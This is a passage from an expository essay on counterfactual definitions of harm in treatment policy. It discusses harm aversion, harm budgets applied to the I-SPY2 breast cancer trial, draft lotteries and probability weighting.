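The circle also depends on changing the default. The first comparison measures harm against no treatment, the second against strong antibiotics and the third against weak antibiotics. If the service keeps one default throughout, it can give each treatment a single score, the number of patients it benefits minus the number it harms:

| Default | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
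|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 to +200 | −400 to −200 |
| Strong antibiotics | −200 to 0 | 0 | 0 to +200 |
| Weak antibiotics | +200 to +400 | −200 to 0 | 0 |

Rankings based on single scores can't be circular. Although the trials give only ranges, the order in each row is clear apart from possible ties. But each default produces a different winner, so the result depends mostly on which default is chosen.

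With a fixed default, the score also doesn't reflect some differences between treatments. In the population of 600, with no treatment as the default, strong antibiotics score +200 and weak antibiotics score −200, even though 400 of the 600 patients would do better on the weak drugs. For each of those 400, either both drugs are better than no treatment or both are worse, so the patient counts the same on either drug. Some, for example, would have latent TB without treatment and a resistant form on either drug, and they count as harmed either way, although one form is worse than the other. The two scores differ only because of the other 200 patients, whom the strong drugs cure and the weak drugs make worse.

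A fixed default also conflicts with medical practice. Sawant and Stensrud define harm relative to the current standard of care, which changes whenever doctors adopt a better treatment. Suppose a patient is given weak antibiotics and develops multidrug-resistant TB. She would have died untreated, but would have recovered on strong antibiotics. If the default is still no treatment, the weak drugs count as having benefited her, even if every other hospital offers the strong ones.

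Richens and colleagues let the question determine the default. This is sensible for judging a single act after the event, but it gives little help to a health service deciding which of three treatments is best.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) argues that there is no real inconsistency. It proves that preferences based on counterfactuals satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if we define them over both what happens to a patient and what would have happened under the alternatives. On this view, giving strong antibiotics instead of no treatment differs from giving strong antibiotics instead of weak ones, so the three preferences don't form a cycle. However, a service that makes the three choices one after another would still end up back at the option it started with.

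For a single choice among all three treatments, Koch and colleagues recommend scoring each one against all the alternatives. This gives a consistent ranking, but the ranking may depend on which treatments are included. Suppose a treatment gets one point for each alternative it beats in each patient, and that patients' outcomes on the three treatments are independent. Among 36 patients, when only strong antibiotics and no treatment are compared, strong antibiotics score 21 points and no treatment scores 15. Adding weak antibiotics reverses their order, with 40 points for no treatment, 36 for strong antibiotics and 32 for weak antibiotics.

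### Switching guns

The tuberculosis problem disappears when there are only two options and two outcomes, but harm aversion can still lead to strange choices. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, imagine someone who must spin the cylinder of a six-chamber revolver containing one bullet and fire it at himself. He can switch to a seven-chamber revolver, also with one bullet, and he obviously should, because it lowers his chance of death from 1/6 to 1/7.

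Assume that the results of the two spins are independent. Out of every 42 cases, the possible combinations are:

| | Survives with seven chambers | Dies with seven chambers |
|---|---|---|
| **Survives with six chambers** | 30 | 5 |
| **Dies with six chambers** | 6 | 1 |

Switching saves him in 6 cases and kills him in 5. Gelman and Mikhaeil apply a rule on which being killed counts twice as much as being saved, with scores of −1 and +0.5. The switch then scores

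0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21

so he should keep the more dangerous gun. The result does not require extreme harm aversion, since any λ above 0.2 leads to the same decision. When harms count double, he should refuse every new gun with fewer than eleven chambers. If 42,000 people had to play, the rule would keep them all on the six-chamber gun, and 7,000 would die instead of 6,000.

One solution is to look only at outcomes and choose the gun with the higher survival rate, as the population-level criterion would. Gelman and Mikhaeil consider this "too easy" because it gives up on "first, do no harm" altogether. They prefer to change what counts as a potential outcome. In the calculation above, each player has a fixed outcome for each gun, which is either survival or death. With *stochastic potential outcomes*, a player has a chance of survival with each gun instead. Every player's chance rises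 from 5/6 to 6/7, so nobody is harmed, and the switch scores

0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = +1/84

The two calculations use the same probabilities but apply the steps in a different order. The first classifies each combination of outcomes as a harm or a benefit and then averages the scores. The second averages each player's possible outcomes for each gun and then classifies the change as a harm or a benefit. The order would not matter if harms and benefits had equal weight. When harms weigh more, the first calculation applies the extra penalty to every chance that the switch kills a player, while the second offsets those chances against the chances that it saves him.

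The second calculation gives the same score as the first would if the new gun never killed anyone who would have survived the old one. Switching would then save one player in 42 and kill none. So averaging first has the same effect as assuming that harm is as low as the survival rates allow.

### Is there such a thing as a person whom the new gun would kill?

The case for averaging first is that a player's fate depends on the spin and not on anything about him. In his blog post *A counterexample to the potential outcomes model for causal inference* (2021), Gelman reports a similar example from a correspondent named Vickers. Everyone tosses two coins and is executed if either lands heads. Taking away one coin lowers the chance of death from 75 to 50 per cent, but there are no hidden types of people who would or would not respond to losing a coin. Dawid and Senn have similar doubts about response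 types in medicine.

The usual framework rules out this sort of randomness through the *stable unit treatment value assumption*. Part of this assumption is that a person's outcome under a treatment is the same however she comes to receive it. Gelman and Mikhaeil drop this part because spinning the same cylinder twice can give different results.

Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, distinguishes two readings of the game. The probabilities might reflect our ignorance of facts that already determine the result, or the spin might be truly unpredictable. The joint probabilities are the same on both readings, including the 5 in 42 chance of surviving with the old gun and dying with the new one. It would be odd if a player had to know which reading is correct before choosing a gun.

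### Two snakebite antidotes

Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast the game with a medical case that has the same numbers. A snakebite is fatal without treatment. The current antidote saves everyone except the 1/6 of people with a particular genetic condition. A new antidote saves everyone except the 1/7 with a different condition. The two conditions occur independently, and doctors must give everyone the same antidote.

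Of every 42 patients, switching would save 6 and kill 5, as in Russian roulette. But here the 5 have a gene that makes the new antidote fail, and they would always survive on the current one. Each patient's chance of survival on each antidote is either 0 or 1, so averaging her possible outcomes first doesn't change the result. The switch scores −1/21 either way, and a doctor who counts harms double should keep the current antidote.

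Gelman and Mikhaeil think this could be defensible and compare it to the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of another. They suggest that a policy of sacrificing some people to save others could reduce people's control over their own lives. They say this concern doesn't arise in Russian roulette because switching guns harms no identifiable person.

This explains why someone might treat the cases differently, but a patient might not want her doctor to. If nobody has tested her genes, switching antidotes lowers her chance of death from 1/6 to 1/7, just as switching guns would. Gelman and Mikhaeil themselves say that choosing one antidote for everybody is equivalent to treating a single patient with unknown genes. She would have a reason to refuse the new antidote if she knew she had the second condition, but if she doesn't know, she has the same reason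 to switch as the roulette player. Whether her doctor should give weight to victims nobody can identify is a further moral question.

### Customers sorted by Social Security number

Gelman and Mikhaeil give another example to show that the choice of calculation depends on more than whether outcomes are fixed or random. The snakebite case alone might suggest using the first calculation for fixed outcomes and the second for random ones. In their example, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6. It can intervene so that it instead loses every customer whose number is divisible by 7.

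In every 42 consecutive numbers, the intervention keeps 6 customers whom the company would have lost, loses 5 whom it would have kept, and makes no difference to the one whose number is divisible by both 6 and 7. These outcomes aren't random, so the company could list the customers' names in advance. But the groups don't differ in any way that matters to the company, so Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat the losses as random and average over them. The intervention then reduces the loss by 1/42 of customers.

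They conclude that the right description depends on why someone cares about harm. If the company is worried about the disruption of replacing existing customers with new ones, it might still count each loss separately. If it cares only about how many customers remain, it should average.

The example also makes their remark about roulette harder to generalise. They said that switching guns was acceptable partly because no identifiable person suffers from it, but the customers whose numbers are divisible by 7 are identifiable. If a government applied the same rule to deaths, those people would know that the policy was going to kill them and would be unlikely to accept that their numbers were irrelevant. Averaging over customers seems reasonable for a company's sales figures, but averaging seems much less reasonable for people who can find out in advance that they will die.

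### When averaging first still leaves room for harm

Koch and colleagues raise two objections to stochastic potential outcomes. First, a rule for fixed outcomes can be extended to chances in more than one way. Gelman and Mikhaeil halve the increase in a player's chance of survival, but one could instead multiply the chance of dying with one gun by the chance of surviving with the other. That rule agrees with the original whenever each outcome is certain, and in roulette it gives −1/21 again. Anyone who prefers Gelman and Mikhaeil's extension needs a reason beyond the original rule.

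Second, they argue that averaging first removes the concern with harm Gelman and Mikhaeil wanted to keep. When everyone has the same chances, as in roulette, the new rule favours the option with the higher survival rate however large λ is, so it makes the same choice as the solution Gelman and Mikhaeil rejected as too easy.

Koch and colleagues also deny that the original −1/21 is always absurd. They imagine a judge who can release a defendant or set cash bail, where 1/6 of defendants would be rearrested after release and 1/7 after bail. If the outcomes are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 6 defendants in 42 and causes it for 5. A judge who gives extra weight to harm caused by state coercion might reasonably choose release. But she could also choose release by subtracting some utility whenever she sets bail, without considering what would have happened to each defendant otherwise.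 Koch and colleagues accept that a standard utility with such a deduction can favour the option with worse outcomes, so the bail example doesn't show that she needs counterfactuals.

Gelman writes that counterfactual utilities can make sense psychologically but not as a guide to how institutions should make decisions. His comment, a response to Sawant and Stensrud's paper, appears on his blog under the heading *Survey Statistics*.

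Averaging first still allows for harm aversion when a treatment raises some people's chances and lowers others'. Gelman and Mikhaeil describe patients with two kinds of headache. The current treatment never works on migraines but has some chance of working on other headaches. A new treatment helps some migraine patients but works less well than the current one on other headaches.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. The new treatment always relieves 30 of the migraine patients and never relieves the other 70. For the other headaches, it lowers each patient's chance of relief from 80 to 70 per cent. If we average first, the benefit is 30 and the harm is 100 × 0.1 = 10. When harms count double, the new treatment scores 30 − 20 = +10. With λ = 3, it scores 30 − 40 = −10, even though it relieves 20 more patients overall.

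Now suppose that every patient's response is fixed in advance, and that among the non-migraine patients the responses to the two treatments are independent. The new treatment would relieve 14 of them whom the old one would not, and fail to relieve 24 whom the old one would. The benefit rises to 44 and the harm to 24, so when harms count double the score falls to 44 − 48 = −4. Relief rates in a randomised trial would be the same in both cases, so the doctors couldn't determine from the trial which calculation to use.

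## A breast cancer trial with a limit on harm

A doctor who gives extra weight to harm often can't apply her rule, because trials don't show how many patients a treatment harms. She can instead set a limit on total harm in advance, assume that every treatment does as much harm as the trial results allow, and look for the policy with the best average outcome among those that stay within the limit. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, develop a general version of this approach and apply it to data from I-SPY2, a trial of breast cancer drugs.

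### A budget for harm

The approach starts from a policy already in use. Each patient currently receives some treatment Z, and the health service can leave her on it or move her to another one, Z′. If Y(z) is her outcome on treatment z, the service should choose the moves that

maximise the average of Y(Z′), subject to: worst-case average of h(Y(Z′) − Y(Z)) ≤ B

Here h is the harm to one patient, usually measured by the size of her loss, as in Richens and colleagues' formula. When the only outcomes are survival and death, the average of h is the fraction of patients harmed. "Worst-case" means the highest average consistent with the known results of each treatment. B is the budget, the most harm the service will accept. The default is the treatment each patient receives now.

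### Which patients move first

Scauda and colleagues give an example with two groups of patients and three treatments. Suppose that the outcome is survival and that 100 patients from each group are on each treatment, which makes 600 in all. Their survival rates are:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 15% | **65%** | 20% |
| Group 2 | 55% | 65% | **95%** |

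Two hundred patients are already on the best treatment for their group. Moving the other 400 would add 165 survivors, but it could harm up to 45 people. If the budget allows for only 10, the service has to decide who moves first. The solution is to rank the possible moves by a *priority score*:

priority score = average gain ÷ worst-case expected harm

Among patients on treatment A, moving group 1 to B raises survival from 0.15 to 0.65, a gain of 0.50. The move can only harm patients who would survive on A, so the worst-case harm is 0.15 and the score is 0.50/0.15 = 3.3. Moving group 2 to C raises survival from 0.55 to 0.95, a gain of 0.40. Only 5 per cent of this group die on C, so the worst-case harm is 0.05 and the score is 0.40/0.05 = 8, which puts group 2 first despite its smaller gain.

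| Move | Extra survivors | Most it could harm | Score | Score if outcomes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 2, A to C | 40 | 5 | 8.0 | 14.5 |
| Group 2, B to C | 30 | 5 | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| Group 1, A to B | 50 | 15 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| Group 1, C to B | 45 | 20 | 2.3 | 6.4 |

A budget of 10 allows both group 2 moves, which add 70 survivors. If the service ranked the moves by gain alone, it would start with the group 1 patients on A, use up the budget after moving two-thirds of them, and add only 33 survivors.

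This is a knapsack problem with divisible goods. Someone filling a bag that has a weight limit should start with the goods that have the most value per kilogram. If the budget runs out partway through a group, the service moves only some of that group's patients and picks them by lottery.

The score also shows whether a harm-averse service would move a group. If the service subtracts λ times the group's harm from its gain, it will move the group when the gain is greater than λ times the harm, which means the score is above λ. In Mueller and Pearl's example, the men have a score of 0.28/0.21 = 4/3, so a policymaker would withhold the drug from them if λ were above 4/3. The women's score is infinite because the drug harms none of them. Scauda and colleagues consider it uncontroversial that women should come first if there isn't enough of the drug for everyone. But this ranking depends on the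 survey that Mueller and Pearl combined with their trial. On the trial results alone, the worst-case harm is 0.21 for both sexes, so they tie.

*Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (Wu, Jiang and Luo, 2025) proves that for a choice between treating and not treating, a cap tight enough to change the policy has the same effect as some level of harm aversion. In the example above, a budget of 10 leads to the same policy as any λ between 3.3 and 6. The decision maker sets either the total harm, through a cap, or λ, the level of harm aversion, and the other follows from her choice.

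### If the worst case is too pessimistic

The move from A to B in group 1 would harm 15 patients in 100 only if everyone who would survive on A would die on B. If a patient's outcomes on the two treatments are independent, the expected harm is 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.0525 and the score rises to 9.5. For the move from A to C in group 2, the expected harm is 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.0275 and the score rises to 14.5. Group 2 patients on A still go first, but group 1 patients on A now move ahead of group 2 patients on B.

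Independence is the worst case if the outcomes are not negatively correlated, that is, if patients who would survive on one treatment are at least as likely as similar patients to survive on the other. That condition is plausible for many drugs, but a trial can't confirm it.

### Straight to the best treatment

In the solution, each patient either stays on her current treatment or moves directly to the best one for her group, which Scauda and colleagues call "leapfrogging". In group 2, moving 100 patients from A to B would add 10 survivors and could harm 35, while moving them to C would add 40 and could harm only 5. When the outcome is survival, a better treatment leaves fewer deaths, and so fewer patients whom the switch could have harmed. There is therefore no reason to choose an intermediate treatment. The full proof must also cover policies that give similar patients different treatments.

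With more than two outcomes, a treatment with an intermediate average can be the better choice under a limit on harm. In another of their examples, everyone starts on a treatment that gives 30 per cent of patients a score of 2 and the rest a score of 0. A second treatment gives everyone a score of 1. A third gives 60 per cent a score of 2 and the rest a score of 0, so it has the highest average. Moving everyone to the second treatment lowers the scores of 30 per cent of patients by one unit each, an expected harm of 0.3. Moving everyone to the third could lower the same patients' scores by two units each, an expected harm of 0.6. If expected harm is limited to 0.3, the service could move everyone to the second treatment and reach an average of 1, or move half of them to the third and reach 0.9.

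The theorem rules out cases like this by requiring that, for each level of outcome, the best treatment gives patients at least as good a chance of reaching it as any other treatment. The third treatment doesn't meet this condition because only 60 per cent of patients reach a score of 1. None of the three tuberculosis treatments meets it either, so the health service can't use the theorem to choose among them.

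### Ranking the arms of I-SPY2

I-SPY2 tests several drugs at once in women with breast cancer before they have surgery. It compares the drugs with a shared control arm and changes patients' chances of receiving each drug as results come in. Scauda and colleagues use data on 987 patients in ten arms. They divide the patients into four subtypes by whether the tumour has hormone receptors (HR) and whether it has high levels of a protein called HER2. The outcome is *pathologic complete response*, meaning surgeons find no invasive cancer left when they operate.

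For each subtype, the researchers identify the arm with the highest response rate and ask which other arms patients should leave first to join it. This gives 24 possible switches. An arm with a high score is a candidate for dropping in that subtype.

Calculating the scores from the raw response rates shows how the order can change. Both switches below are to pembrolizumab, an immunotherapy drug:

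| Current arm and subtype | Response rate now → after | Gain | Worst-case score | Score if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganitumab, triple-negative (no HR, low HER2) | 33% → 66% | 0.32 (4th) | 0.97 (9th) | 2.8 (5th) |
| Ganetespib, HR-positive and HER2-negative | 12.5% → 30% | 0.175 (14th) | 1.4 (5th) | 2.0 (8th) |

Switching patients off ganitumab brings almost twice the gain of switching them off ganetespib, but a third of the ganitumab patients already respond and could lose that response. Only one in eight ganetespib patients has a response to lose, so switching them ranks higher. If outcomes are independent, switching the ganitumab patients ranks higher again. The ranking therefore depends on an assumption that I-SPY2 can't test.

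The paper sorts the switches into tiers. One switch outranks another if its score is at least 70 per cent likely to be higher, which is a lenient standard. Ranking by gain or assuming non-negative correlation puts only the control arm for triple-negative patients in the top tier. The worst-case score puts three pairs there, all involving the control arm. The paper prints one of the three labels twice, but the response rates suggest that the three subtypes are triple-negative and the two HER2-positive ones. In the top tier, all three methods recommend moving patients off the control treatment, and they differ mainly in how many subtypes this covers.

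Most of the ranking below that is uncertain. In simulations with groups as small as those in the trial, the method found only about half of the true top three or top six. Apart from the control arm, the switch with the highest worst-case score is from the drug AMG386 in the HR-negative, HER2-positive subtype, where the response rate comes from four patients. Scauda and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration, not clinical advice. They also warn that the trial assigned treatments using more detailed biomarkers than the four subtypes, so the raw response rates may not reflect each drug's effect across a whole subtype.

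"Harm" in this analysis means only losing a complete response. If pembrolizumab has worse side effects than the drug it replaces, the score does not include them. Wu and colleagues introduce their paper with a case where this would matter. In a trial of 1,690 patients with severe sepsis, the drug Xigris reduced the 28-day death rate from 31 per cent to about 25 per cent. A later analysis linked it to a 1.5 per cent increase in serious bleeding, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2011. A cap on deaths caused by the drug would have counted the bleeding only when it was fatal.

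### The worst-off may have to wait

Scauda and colleagues call their ranking "lexical", a term they connect with the philosopher John Rawls. In his difference principle, Rawls judges social and economic inequalities by how they affect the prospects of the least advantaged. The strict, lexical form of such a rule gives priority to the worst-off, and the next worst-off count only to break ties.

The researchers accept that the resemblance is limited. Their method also ranks people, but it gives priority to those who can gain a lot with little risk of harm. In the example with three treatments, group 1 patients on A have the lowest chance of survival, at 15 per cent, but they rank third, behind group 2 patients on B, whose chance is already 65 per cent. A follower of Rawls would presumably start with the group 1 patients on A. The harm budget protects people from becoming worse off than they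 are now, however well off they are.

The researchers describe their position as a middle ground between maximising total welfare and giving strict priority to the worst-off. It seems closer to the first, because the aim is still the highest average and the budget only limits how the service may pursue it.

### What a worst-case cap costs

The worst-case figure in these methods derives from Kallus's bounds on the fraction harmed. He applied them to French data on three programmes for unemployed people: standard benefits, publicly run counselling and privately run counselling. Slightly more people found work within six months with public counselling than with private, so a government might switch to public counselling, especially if it were cheaper.

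Without information about the jobseekers, the lower limit on harm from this switch was zero. When Kallus used their recorded features, the limit rose above zero, so some people must have been harmed. He couldn't identify them individually, but the lower limit comes entirely from groups that do worse on average after the switch, and he suggests starting the search there. Applying the population-level criterion would identify the same groups.

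A cap on harm uses the upper limit, which is often much higher than the true figure. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, give an idea of what this costs. They took data on 672 children from a study of specialist home visits and simulated each child's outcome both with and without the visits, so they knew exactly whom the visits would harm. Visiting every family would have harmed 65 children. The researchers set a limit of 13 and compared three policies:

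| Policy | Net number who benefit | Number harmed |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 158 | 19 |
| Cap, assuming no negative correlation | 84 | 10 |
| Cap, worst case | 49 | 6 |

The worst-case cap prevented 13 harms, but a net 109 children missed out on a benefit, or about eight for each harm prevented. Harm under the cap was also less than half of what it allowed.

Much of this lost benefit comes from not knowing the true level of harm. If the researchers had known that the uncapped policy would harm 19 children, they could have visited a random 68 per cent of the families it selected. This would have met the limit of 13 on average, with a net benefit of about 107, more than either capped policy achieved. The simulation also favours the assumption behind the middle row, because it drew each child's two outcomes separately and so made the assumption true.

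Wu and colleagues agree that worst-case caps may be too conservative. They suggest asking experts for a plausible range for the correlation between patients' outcomes. Even agreeing that the correlation is positive can lower the cap a lot. But the experts would be estimating something nobody has observed, and if they are too optimistic, the policy can exceed its budget.

### Guarantees, repeated decisions and causal paths

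Most of these methods also depend on a statistical model to predict how people will respond. If the model is wrong, a policy can exceed its cap even when the worst-case formula is right. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) avoids this problem for randomised trials. The method sets aside some of the trial's participants and flags those whom the treatment might have harmed, because they had either a bad outcome with it or a good outcome without it. Roughly, it treats a new person only if few of the flagged people looked as safe as she does. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the policy is then less useful.

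They test this on an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. Harm here means that someone keeps a belief that would have weakened after a neutral conversation. The researchers capped it at 2.5 per cent:

| Policy for 667 people | Receive the persuasive chat | Estimated worst-case harm | End with a weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
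| Capped | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Everybody | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |

The cap reduced the benefit much less here than in the home-visit simulation. It left out 62 people, and about 13 fewer ended with a weak belief, although the standard errors on these success rates are more than 2 percentage points. The guarantee limits the expected number of people harmed, averaged over possible trials and future users, so a particular rollout could still harm more than 2.5 per cent.

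Treatment often involves a series of decisions. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a penalty for harm at each step instead of setting a cap. In their example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the best total outcome, 30, but leaves half of the patients worse off at each stage than medication would. Switching to medication at the second stage lowers the total to 29 and the average harm rate from 1/2 to 1/4. The method requires assuming a correlation between outcomes, and the researchers recommend varying it to see whether the conclusions hold. The harm rate is the same whether two patients are worse off at both stages or all four are worse off once.

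Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, separate the harm a treatment does directly from the harm it does through something else it changes, such as toxicity. The direct and indirect effects can cancel out. In one of their examples, the direct effect harms half of the population and the indirect effect reverses that harm. The direct effect helps the other half, and the indirect effect undoes the benefit. Each path harms 50 per cent of people, but nobody ends up worse off. Knowing the harm on each path could help a drug company that wants to remove a side effect. It is less clear that this harm should count against the drug, since every patient has the same outcome with or without it.

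### Who sets the budget, and whom it protects

None of these papers explains how much harm is acceptable. Scauda and colleagues take B as given, and Li and colleagues' 2023 paper leaves the question to future research. Wu and colleagues suggest trying several levels of harm aversion, calculating the cap each implies, and choosing whichever looks reasonable. This also reveals caps so loose that they change nothing or so tight that nobody gets treated. In the example with 600 patients, any budget of 45 or more has no effect.

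A fixed limit on harm has odd consequences. Harm below the limit doesn't count against a decision, so a service far enough below it would move a group to another treatment even if this saved 101 people and killed 100. Once the service reaches the limit, it can't cause one more harm, however large the benefit.

A patient's treatment also depends on who else is in the population. With a budget of 10 harms among 600 patients, none of the group 1 patients on A can move, because group 2 uses the whole budget. At a hospital that treats only group 1, the same percentage would allow 5 harms among 300 patients, and a third of those on A could move. The result also depends on the period the budget covers. Scauda and colleagues suggest that regulators could repeat the process as new data arrive. If a regulator granted a new budget of 10 each year, all 400 patients would have moved after five years.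 The worst-case total would be 45 harms, the same as if they had all moved at once, but some patients would have died while waiting.

The budget limits harm as a share of the whole population, so it doesn't protect any particular person, as Scauda and colleagues say. Only the patients who move bear the risk. A budget of 10 in 600 is less than 2 per cent, but each of the 200 patients who move under it has up to a 5 per cent chance of being harmed. With a budget of 25, the group 1 patients on A would also move, and their risk could be as high as 15 per cent.

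One response is to give each group its own cap. Jin and Egami extend their guarantee to subgroups, while Scauda and colleagues note that adding more caps generally means giving up the single ranking. But a separate cap can leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. If the service allowed no more than 5 per cent harm in any of the six groups of 100, it could move everyone in group 2 but only a third of the group 1 patients who are on A. The other 67 would stay on a treatment with 15 per cent survival instead of moving to one with 65 per cent, and about 33 of them would die as a result.

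## A military draft and the spreading of a fixed risk

A harm budget limits how many people a policy may hurt, but it doesn't settle how to spread the risk. A military draft isolates the question of how to spread it. If the harm is having to serve, and the army needs a set number of men, the total expected harm is the same however the government picks them. Heidari and colleagues use the American draft to ask why people prefer some ways of spreading a fixed harm to others.

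### Seven years of waiting, or one

For much of the Vietnam War, local draft boards called eligible men between 18½ and 25, oldest first. According to the Selective Service System's *Changes From Vietnam to Now*, a man spent his early twenties not knowing whether the army would take him. President Nixon's *Special Message to the Congress on Reforming the Military Draft* (1969) proposed cutting the period of greatest risk from seven years to one. Men would enter the pool at 19, and boards would call them in an order set by a random draw of birthdays. Anyone still uncalled after a year would move to a lower priority group. Congress had repealed the oldest-first rule by that November, when Nixon issued *Proclamation 3945* (1969). A draft today would work much the same way. According to the Selective Service System's *Lottery*, boards would call men turning 20 first, then those turning 21, and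 so on up to 25.

Heidari and colleagues interpret the reform as a move from diffuse to concentrated risk. The army takes the same number of men, but at any moment one age group has a high chance of being called up and the others have a low one. The agency claims that this reduces the total uncertainty, which is puzzling because the probabilities still add up to the same number.

The actual draft was more complicated than this. The old system called the oldest eligible men first, rather than holding a lottery among all of them. The reform mostly concentrated each man's risk into a shorter period. It did not reduce the number of men exposed to the risk over their lifetimes, because each year's 19-year-olds entered the pool.

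### Why two people at even odds score lowest

People who overrate small risks also tend to underrate large ones. Probability weighting represents both tendencies by replacing each probability p with a weight w(p). The curve rises steeply from 0, flattens, crosses the line w(p) = p at about one third, and then rises steeply to 1. Economists call this shape an inverse S. This weighting may explain why people buy lottery tickets that cost more than they pay out on average.

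The economist Drazen Prelec proposed a widely used formula for the curve:

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

Here α sets how much the curve bends and β sets its height. With β = 1, the curve crosses the line w(p) = p at p = 1/e, or about 0.37, for any α below 1.

Heidari and colleagues measure the perceived harm of a policy by adding up everyone's weights. In the earlier example of one unit of harm and 100 people, with α = 0.65 and β = 1, the totals are:

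| Who bears the risk | Chance of harm for each | Weight for each | Perceived total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two people | 1/2 | 0.455 | 0.91 |
| Three people | 1/3 | 0.345 | 1.04 |
| Ten people | 1/10 | 0.179 | 1.79 |
| All 100 | 1/100 | 0.067 | 6.73 |

Tossing a coin between two people has the lowest perceived total, and a lottery among all 100 has by far the highest. Heidari and colleagues prove that with β = 1 the coin toss is best for every α below 1, however large the population. This is because a weight is smaller than the true probability only when that probability is between 0.37 and 1, and one unit of harm can't give more than two people a risk that high.

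The result does depend on β. Heidari and colleagues draw their example curves with β = 0.5. With that value and α still at 0.65, an even chance of harm has a weight of 0.67, so the coin toss totals 1.35 and singling out one victim scores best. The coin toss scores better than singling out one victim only if people give an even chance a weight below 0.5. Prelec's observation that the curves in empirical studies cross the diagonal, where weight equals probability, at about one third suggests that they do.

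Weighting can also be applied to one man's years of waiting, although the model only adds up weights across people. Suppose his overall chance of a call-up is one in three. The weight is 0.35 if the whole risk falls in a single year, but the weights add up to 0.89 if the risk is split into seven yearly chances of 1 in 21. This comparison fits Nixon's reform better than the one between large and small pools of men.

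### The general result for harms and benefits

Let ℓ be the probability at which the curve stops flattening and starts to steepen, which is also 0.37 when β = 1. For any amount of harm, the allocation with the least perceived harm gives at most one person a risk above zero but below ℓ. Everyone else has either no risk or the same risk, which is at least ℓ.

The proof has two steps:

- **Below ℓ**, the curve flattens as it rises. If two people both have small risks, moving risk from one to the other lowers the total weight.
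- **Above ℓ**, the curve steepens. If two people have unequal risks, evening them out lowers the total weight.

The number of people at risk therefore depends on the amount of harm to allocate, not the size of the population. With the values in the table, a country that needs 100 conscripts should put about 134 men in the pool, each with a 75 per cent chance of being called up.

The real draft was much less concentrated. According to *Everything You Need to Know About the Military Draft*, the army called men born on 125 of the 365 days of 1951 and on 95 days of 1952, or about a third and a quarter of birthdays. Both shares are slightly below the point where weighting starts to make risks look smaller. So the model may explain why the government preferred a smaller pool, but the best pool under the model would have been far smaller than the one the government chose.

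Heidari and colleagues' pollution example has a similar problem. A company can dispose of toxic waste in three ways, each causing three expected deaths. It could bury the waste beside a house where three people live, spread it over a community, or vent it over a city of three million, giving each resident a one in a million chance of a fatal disease. Heidari and colleagues suggest that spreading it over the community may produce the least discomfort. With β = 1, though, this beats burying the waste only if the community has no more than eight people. Under the same weights as before, three expected deaths count as about 90 in a community of 3,000 and about 12,000 in the city.

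The closest match to the coin toss is a machine that some American states used for lethal injections. It had two sets of syringes and two switches, which two operators threw at the same time. A computer chose which set reached the prisoner and then erased the record, so each operator had a 50 per cent chance of having killed him. The operators' uncertainty is permanent, whereas the uncertainty in a draft ends when the notices arrive, and the conscripts then bear the harm in full. But weighting may not be needed to explain the machine, because adding a second operator is also the simplest way to create doubt.

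For benefits, the aim is to maximise the perceived total, which leads to a very different result. When prizes are scarce, the best policy is a lottery open to everyone, because people overrate a small chance of winning. One prize among 100 people has a perceived value of 6.73 if everyone has a chance of winning it, but only 1 if it goes to a named person. When prizes are more plentiful, the best policy guarantees them to some people and holds a lottery for the rest. With 100 people and β = 1, the best policy certainly includes some guarantees once there are 38 prizes.

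Some American states allocate hunting permits in this way. Hunters who have missed out for enough years are guaranteed a permit, and the rest enter a draw. In the late 2000s, Montana's queue was so long that hunters could wait decades for the most prized permits, so the state set aside a few for a random draw to attract younger hunters.

The contrast between harms and benefits creates a problem that the paper doesn't discuss, because a draft can be described as either. Conscripting one man in 100 is the same as exempting 99. If we count conscription as a harm, the coin toss looks better than singling out one man, because its perceived total harm is 0.91 rather than 1. If we count exemption as a benefit, singling him out looks better, with a perceived total benefit of 99 against 98.9 for the coin toss. This happens because people underrate an even chance of escaping service just as they underrate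 an even chance of having to serve. A government could therefore change which policy looks better by rewording the announcement.

### Do people care more about identified victims?

Heidari and colleagues cite the *identifiable victim effect* to explain why singling out one person seems so unfair. This is the tendency to do more for a particular person in danger than for an unknown one. In 1987, Americans gave over $700,000 to the family of Jessica McClure, a toddler who spent 58 hours trapped in a well. It is much harder to raise money for preventive care that could save hundreds of children.

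Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, tested four possible causes of the effect. Identified victims are described more vividly, they are certain to die without help, the danger has usually already struck, and they make up the whole group at risk. In the first study, 127 people read pairs of scenarios that differed in one of these respects. Some rated each scenario separately, while others compared the two.

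Only the share of the group at risk had a consistent effect. One scenario described a programme that would save all 25 people who die each year at a highway interchange, and the other described a programme that would save 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads. Of the 86 people who rated them separately, 44 rated the interchange programme higher and 13 rated the national one higher. Of the 41 who compared them directly, 21 chose the interchange programme and 3 the national one. Certain deaths also received higher ratings than uncertain ones when people rated them separately, but the difference was not significant when people compared them directly. Vivid details made no significant difference, and people who rated the scenarios separately slightly preferred acting before the danger struck.

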